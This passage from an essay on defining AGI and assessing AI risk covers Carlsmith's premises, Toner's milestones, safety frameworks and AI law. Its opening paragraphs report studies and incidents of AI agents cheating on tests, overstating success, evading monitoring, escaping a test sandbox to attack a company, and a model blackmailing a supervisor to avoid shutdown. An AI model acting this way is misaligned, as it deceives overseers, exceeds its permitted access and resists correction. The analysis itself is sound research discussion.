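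Measured cheating rates also depend partly on the test setting. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models, in which agents could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found serious cases of agents overstating their success in around 2% of them, and of agents evading monitoring in a similar share.

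Cheating is also different from having goals of one's own. An agent that tampers with a scoring program is usually pursuing its assigned goal, or at least the score that stands for it, by means nobody wanted. But cheating can still lead to some of the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts. In July 2026, as Faisal recounts, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. They sought unauthorised access because it would help with a short-term task, and this required no long-term plan.

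Resistance to shutdown has appeared too. Cappelen and colleagues cite a report that, in a fictional scenario Anthropic set up as a test, a Claude model tried to blackmail its supervisor to keep from being shut down. Both cases are evidence for Thorstad's second claim, that some agents will pursue power or survival as a means, but neither comes close to the degree of power-seeking in his third claim.

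We also can't tell from the rates how stronger systems will behave. Better training might reduce cheating further, or it might teach models to cheat in ways that testers miss. A weak AI may behave well only because cheating would fail, as in the example where an attempt became worthwhile at an 85% chance of success. Faisal mentions research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously, so even minor cheating may lead to worse problems.

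### Claims that AGI would be harmless

A level of capability does not imply either dangerous or safe goals. The claim that "AGI will do as it is told" therefore needs a further premise, just as "AGI will fight back" does. Having no basis for calling a system dangerous is not a reason to treat it as safe.

A Scientist AI that its owners never connect to anything could be only a tool. People who expect AGI to be harmless often say this of AGI in general, but they are then predicting that companies will choose such designs and that users won't turn them into agents. Others point out, correctly, that today's models mostly do what people ask. But at Astra's rate of 0.8%, a model that carried out a million tasks a day would cheat on about 8,000 of them. AISI adds that the harm could grow even if the rate stayed the same, because more capable models may find ways to cheat that do more damage and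 are harder to detect.

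## Risk arguments stated without the term AGI

Anyone who thinks advanced AI is dangerous can argue this without the term "AGI" by naming the properties that would make a system dangerous. This helps only if the new terms are clearer than "AGI". Philosophers and forecasters have tried this, as have companies and governments, which need terms they can apply to actual models.

### Carlsmith's six premises

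Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out the whole argument for catastrophe and gives each step a probability. He remarks that "AGI" sometimes means little more than "the big AI thing; *real* AI; the special sauce", and he doesn't think the danger requires AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. He writes instead about systems with three properties:

- Advanced capabilities: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
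- Agentic planning: it makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: its model of the world is good enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

He calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". The table gives his six premises about the period up to 2070. Each probability assumes the earlier premises are true, so the running total is the product of all the probabilities so far.

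| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some will seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
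| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but left the figures for the six premises unchanged.

He asks readers to treat all these numbers as tentative. When he tried low and high estimates for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also worries that people are reluctant to call any premise nearly certain, so an argument with more premises tends to get a lower total. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and assigned them 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. This is only mildly reassuring, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. The total also leaves out catastrophes that don't fit every premise, for which he would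 add a percentage point or two.

### Are the new terms clearer?

"Planning" and "strategic awareness" are clearer terms than "AGI", largely because Carlsmith says which existing systems have these properties. AlphaGo plans, since it uses a model of the game to choose its moves, but it has no strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. A thermostat doesn't plan. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't count as a planner unless it produces the plan to achieve some objective. A strategically aware system should be able to judge, about as well as people can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it must use those judgements in its plans.

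Some cases are still borderline. Carlsmith couldn't tell whether AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, was really planning ahead. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) discusses his premises alongside a narrower idea, "situational awareness", meaning that a system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. Researchers can test for this more easily, but a system could know that it was in training without knowing how power would help it.

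The first property is much vaguer. In short text conversations, AI has already changed people's opinions more than elite debaters did, so today's models might count as having advanced capabilities in persuasion. But it is doubtful that winning such conversations brings "significant power". Carlsmith admits that the standard is imprecise. He set it low on purpose and accepts that it may include systems that aren't very threatening.

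Treating the first premise as certain and keeping his other figures would raise the total from 5.1% to 7.9%. But those figures depend on the kind of system he had in mind. A system that only just qualified would be much less likely to disempower humanity, so the fifth premise should have a lower probability.

Like "tall", the phrase "strong incentives" in the second premise has no sharp cutoff. Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly. In his sense, if people want tables and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, there is an incentive to make flammable tables. The second premise could therefore be true even if customers had no interest in planning or strategic awareness, as long as useful AI couldn't be built without them. Evidence about what companies build and sell can help settle whether the premise is true.

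Much of the trouble with "AGI" reappears in the third premise, which compares the difficulty of two engineering projects and relies on the idea that an AI has objectives. Someone who doubts that we know what general intelligence is may also doubt that we know what it means for a neural network to have an objective. Carlsmith lists muddled concepts in this area among the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead. He responds that a system only has to behave enough like a planner for us to predict its behaviour by treating it as one. That is reasonable, since people can predict that a chess program will defend its king without working out what goes on inside it. But predicting chess moves is easier than predicting what a system will do in situations that nobody has tested.

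The fourth premise has the most exact threshold, $1 trillion in 2021 dollars, or about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. The cause of the damage would be harder to establish than the amount. If AI trading systems wiped out a trillion dollars of savings, investigators could add up the losses and still disagree about whether the systems had been seeking power, made a mistake, or done what reckless owners asked.

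In extreme cases it is clear that people have permanently lost power, but it is harder to tell if they still vote and own companies but cannot switch off the machines that run everything. The sixth premise, that this loss of power would be an existential catastrophe, depends on values. Carlsmith roughly follows the philosopher Toby Ord in counting an event as an existential catastrophe if it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation. Someone who expected AI to create a wonderful future without us could accept the first five premises and reject the sixth, and no definition of AGI would settle that disagreement.

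Carlsmith invites readers to substitute more exact terms. He prefers the threshold at which machines do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. This change leaves the structure of the argument intact but may alter the probabilities. Someone who adopts the stricter threshold might lower the first premise to 40% because such machines are harder to build, and raise the fifth to 65% because they are harder to stop. The total would still be 5.1%. Two people can therefore agree on the total and disagree about how the catastrophe would happen. They can also give different figures for a premise because they interpret it differently. Carlsmith thinks the overall probability that humanity permanently loses power is less ambiguous than the steps leading to it.

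### Defining AI by its effects

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". This definition avoids the question of what intelligence is. Carlsmith quotes it and cites a model by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, that put the probability of transformative AI by 2070 at more than 65%. Her model started from the human brain and extrapolated from trends in machine learning.

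The term "transformative AI" is useful for people who want to know when to expect upheaval. A transformative system doesn't have to resemble a person, and a collection of narrow systems could qualify if together they changed the world enough. But nobody can tell whether a new model is transformative by examining it, because the definition concerns what happens afterwards. Transformative AI will also transform society by definition, which is no evidence that any particular technology will do so. Carlsmith avoids the term because he wants to forecast the transformation, and so needs to describe the systems that might cause it.

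Defining AI by its effects also leaves its goals unspecified. An AI that cured most diseases and did exactly what its operators wanted could be transformative, and so could one that took over the world.

### Toner's milestones

Toner, who thinks "AGI" has become too fuzzy to be useful, recommends that anyone predicting a sudden change name the development that would cause it. She suggests four, each with its own consequence:

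- fully automated AI research and development, which could lead to an intelligence explosion
- AI as adaptable as humans, which could lead to enormous and permanent job losses
- self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people to supply energy, chips or anything else, and could therefore do without them
- AI that is conscious or otherwise has moral status, which should change how people treat it.

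These aren't equally clear. Self-sufficiency is the easiest to check, since an AI that depends on human miners and power-station workers lacks it. Adaptability "as good as a human's" doesn't specify which human. Moral status is the hardest to check. Still, separating the four prevents the common mistake of assuming that anyone who expects AI to replace most workers must also believe that it will be conscious or that it could survive without us.

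Consider the forecast "AGI will arrive by 2030 and cause an intelligence explosion." Two people could argue for years about whether it had come true. Toner's first milestone allows a forecaster to say something like this instead:

1. By the end of 2030, at least one leading company will have developed a new flagship model without any person writing code, choosing experiments or judging the results.
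2. In each of the two years after that, the amount of computing needed to train a model to a given benchmark score will fall at least tenfold.

If people at every company are still choosing the experiments when 2030 ends, the first prediction is false. If the first prediction comes true but the computing needed falls only threefold a year, companies have automated AI research without the predicted explosion. The forecaster would still have to settle some details in advance, such as whether a manager who sets the budget counts as choosing experiments. An outsider would need access to the company's records to check the predictions.

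Neither prediction concerns the AI's goals. A forecaster who expects the new model to resist control needs a third prediction, for example that the model will try to prevent its own shutdown in more than 1% of realistic tests. That prediction could turn out false even if the other two came true.

Toner also suggests more vivid signs for people who expect AI to change the world radically. One is civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. At 2% a year, tenfold growth takes about 116 years, so the two would be easy to tell apart. She prefers such signs to economic statistics, which some experts think might not show even a huge transformation. But a sign this dramatic would come too late to help anyone prepare.

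### Whether a milestone would matter

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that reaching AGI, by any definition, would change much. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Everyone could see when the first bomb worked, and it affected world politics almost immediately. They expect neither to be true of AGI.

Their economic argument is that a technology has large effects only once people adopt it widely. Electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread because businesses had to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work. Even a system that outperformed people on most tests would face the same delays. They imagine a more competent version of o3 that can find and run any software it needs. It could play superhuman chess by downloading a chess program, and it might meet some definitions of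 AGI. But it couldn't learn new skills from experience without further training, and they expect it to fail badly at many real-world tasks.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument about danger on a distinction between capability, which is how well a system can solve the tasks it is set, and power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. They argue that a system's power depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do, so people can keep even a very capable system as a tool, and no level of capability makes control infeasible. They expect businesses to have strong reasons not to use AI without proper oversight, and they want regulation to add to those reasons.

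The distinction is sound, and many discussions of AGI ignore it. The strongest reply is that some capabilities are ways of getting power, so the people who design an AI's starting surroundings may not fully control what it can reach from there. Carlsmith's list of advanced capabilities includes hacking and persuasion for this reason. A bank decides which accounts its employees can open, but an employee who is good at hacking may open the others. The OpenAI agents that broke out of a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face used access that nobody had meant to give them.

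This reply doesn't show that control will fail at some particular level of capability. Defenders can improve their security, including by using AI. Carlsmith himself thinks people may well catch and correct serious failures, especially if AI improves gradually. But he also expects developers to differ greatly in how careful they are, and competition to put pressure on the careful ones. Narayanan and Kapoor show that people can limit an AI's power, and the disagreement is largely about whether enough people will do so.

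The economic argument is weakest for research on AI itself, because an AI company that builds a better research assistant can use it at once, without waiting for hospitals or law firms to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would speed up progress without limit, since research also needs data, computing power and contact with the real world. But they accept that they could be wrong and that AI improving itself might then have some sudden effects, so they recommend early warning systems for it. They add that a system could be AGI and still be far from improving itself, or the other way round. This is a good reason to watch for Toner's first milestone instead of AGI.

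### Thresholds in company policies and laws

AI companies make some safety decisions without deciding whether a model is AGI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety frameworks that list specific dangerous abilities and what the company will do when a model has them. OpenAI's April 2025 version, for example, includes the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI committed to having adequate safeguards in place before releasing a model with that ability.

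"Meaningful help" is vague too, but researchers can investigate it. They could give one group of novices the model and another only a search engine, then compare how far each gets with harmless versions of the same laboratory work.

In Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, who helped to write *A Definition of AGI*, argues that because AI's abilities are so uneven, a system could be weak in some areas and already dangerous in others. He therefore calls for careful scientific evaluation of what it can do. A developer who waited until a model was generally human-level before testing it might test it too late.

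Choosing a threshold is still difficult. Carlsmith knows of no good capability threshold that would separate every dangerous system from every safe one, and he doubts that one exists. A capability threshold also doesn't cover a model's goals, so companies need to test how the model behaves as well.

Laws often use broader categories than AGI. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose AI models", which it describes as showing significant generality and competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks. Toner jokes that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" is "obviously a totally different thing" from artificial general intelligence. The phrases are similar, but the legal definition doesn't compare models with humans or depend on whether they think or want anything.

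The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, would reach that total in less than 12 days. The threshold is convenient for regulators because a company can estimate the figure before training begins. But it measures only the computing used in training, and better methods can produce the same abilities with less. The Act therefore lets companies argue that a model above the threshold is safe enough to be exempt, and lets the European Commission add models below it.

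In the United States, President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity in June 2026 that created a class of "covered frontier models" for voluntary national security oversight but did not introduce formal licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that go further. Each would have a new regulator evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.

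Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, argued in 2025 that the idea of AGI distorts governance by encouraging people to attribute motives to machines and to assume that greater intelligence brings almost unlimited power. He argued that policy-makers then worry about an imaginary all-powerful machine when they should be dealing with particular uses of AI, many of which existing laws and institutions already cover.

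Mueller has a point about rules that take effect when "AGI" arrives, since regulators couldn't tell when that had happened. A hospital's diagnostic program and a bank's lending program also raise different problems, and separate regulators may handle them better. But a single model can write school essays, find software vulnerabilities and answer questions about viruses, so some dangers exist before anybody has chosen a use for it. Governments can address these by testing the model for specific abilities. Mueller's criticism also does little to weaken Carlsmith's argument as a whole, because Carlsmith gives reasons that critics can dispute directly for expecting some systems to seek power, and estimates the probability that they would succeed.

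### The "Super Intelligence" order

President Trump's order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), shows how little a new label can change. It directs federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, reports, websites and other official documents. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Trump calls it "a much more accurate term".

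The order defines Super Intelligence using the definition of artificial intelligence already in US law, which covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives people have defined, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A program that recommends films therefore counts as Super Intelligence, although it falls far short of Bostrom's superintelligence. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that federal law still covers the same range of technologies unless Congress changes it.

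Anyone who reasoned from the label alone could be badly mistaken. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill less than a week before the order. Under the order's definition, the bill as described would seem to ban film recommendations and spam filters. Representative Ted Lieu has said that Congress will reserve the new term for language models that are close to superintelligence or have reached it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Giella found both terms on federal websites, sometimes on the same page.

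The order's request for a new definition could have more effect than the name change. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) notes that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose legislation defining Super Intelligence. If Congress adopted a definition limited to the most capable models and used it in existing AI laws, those laws would no longer cover the film program, whatever agencies called it.
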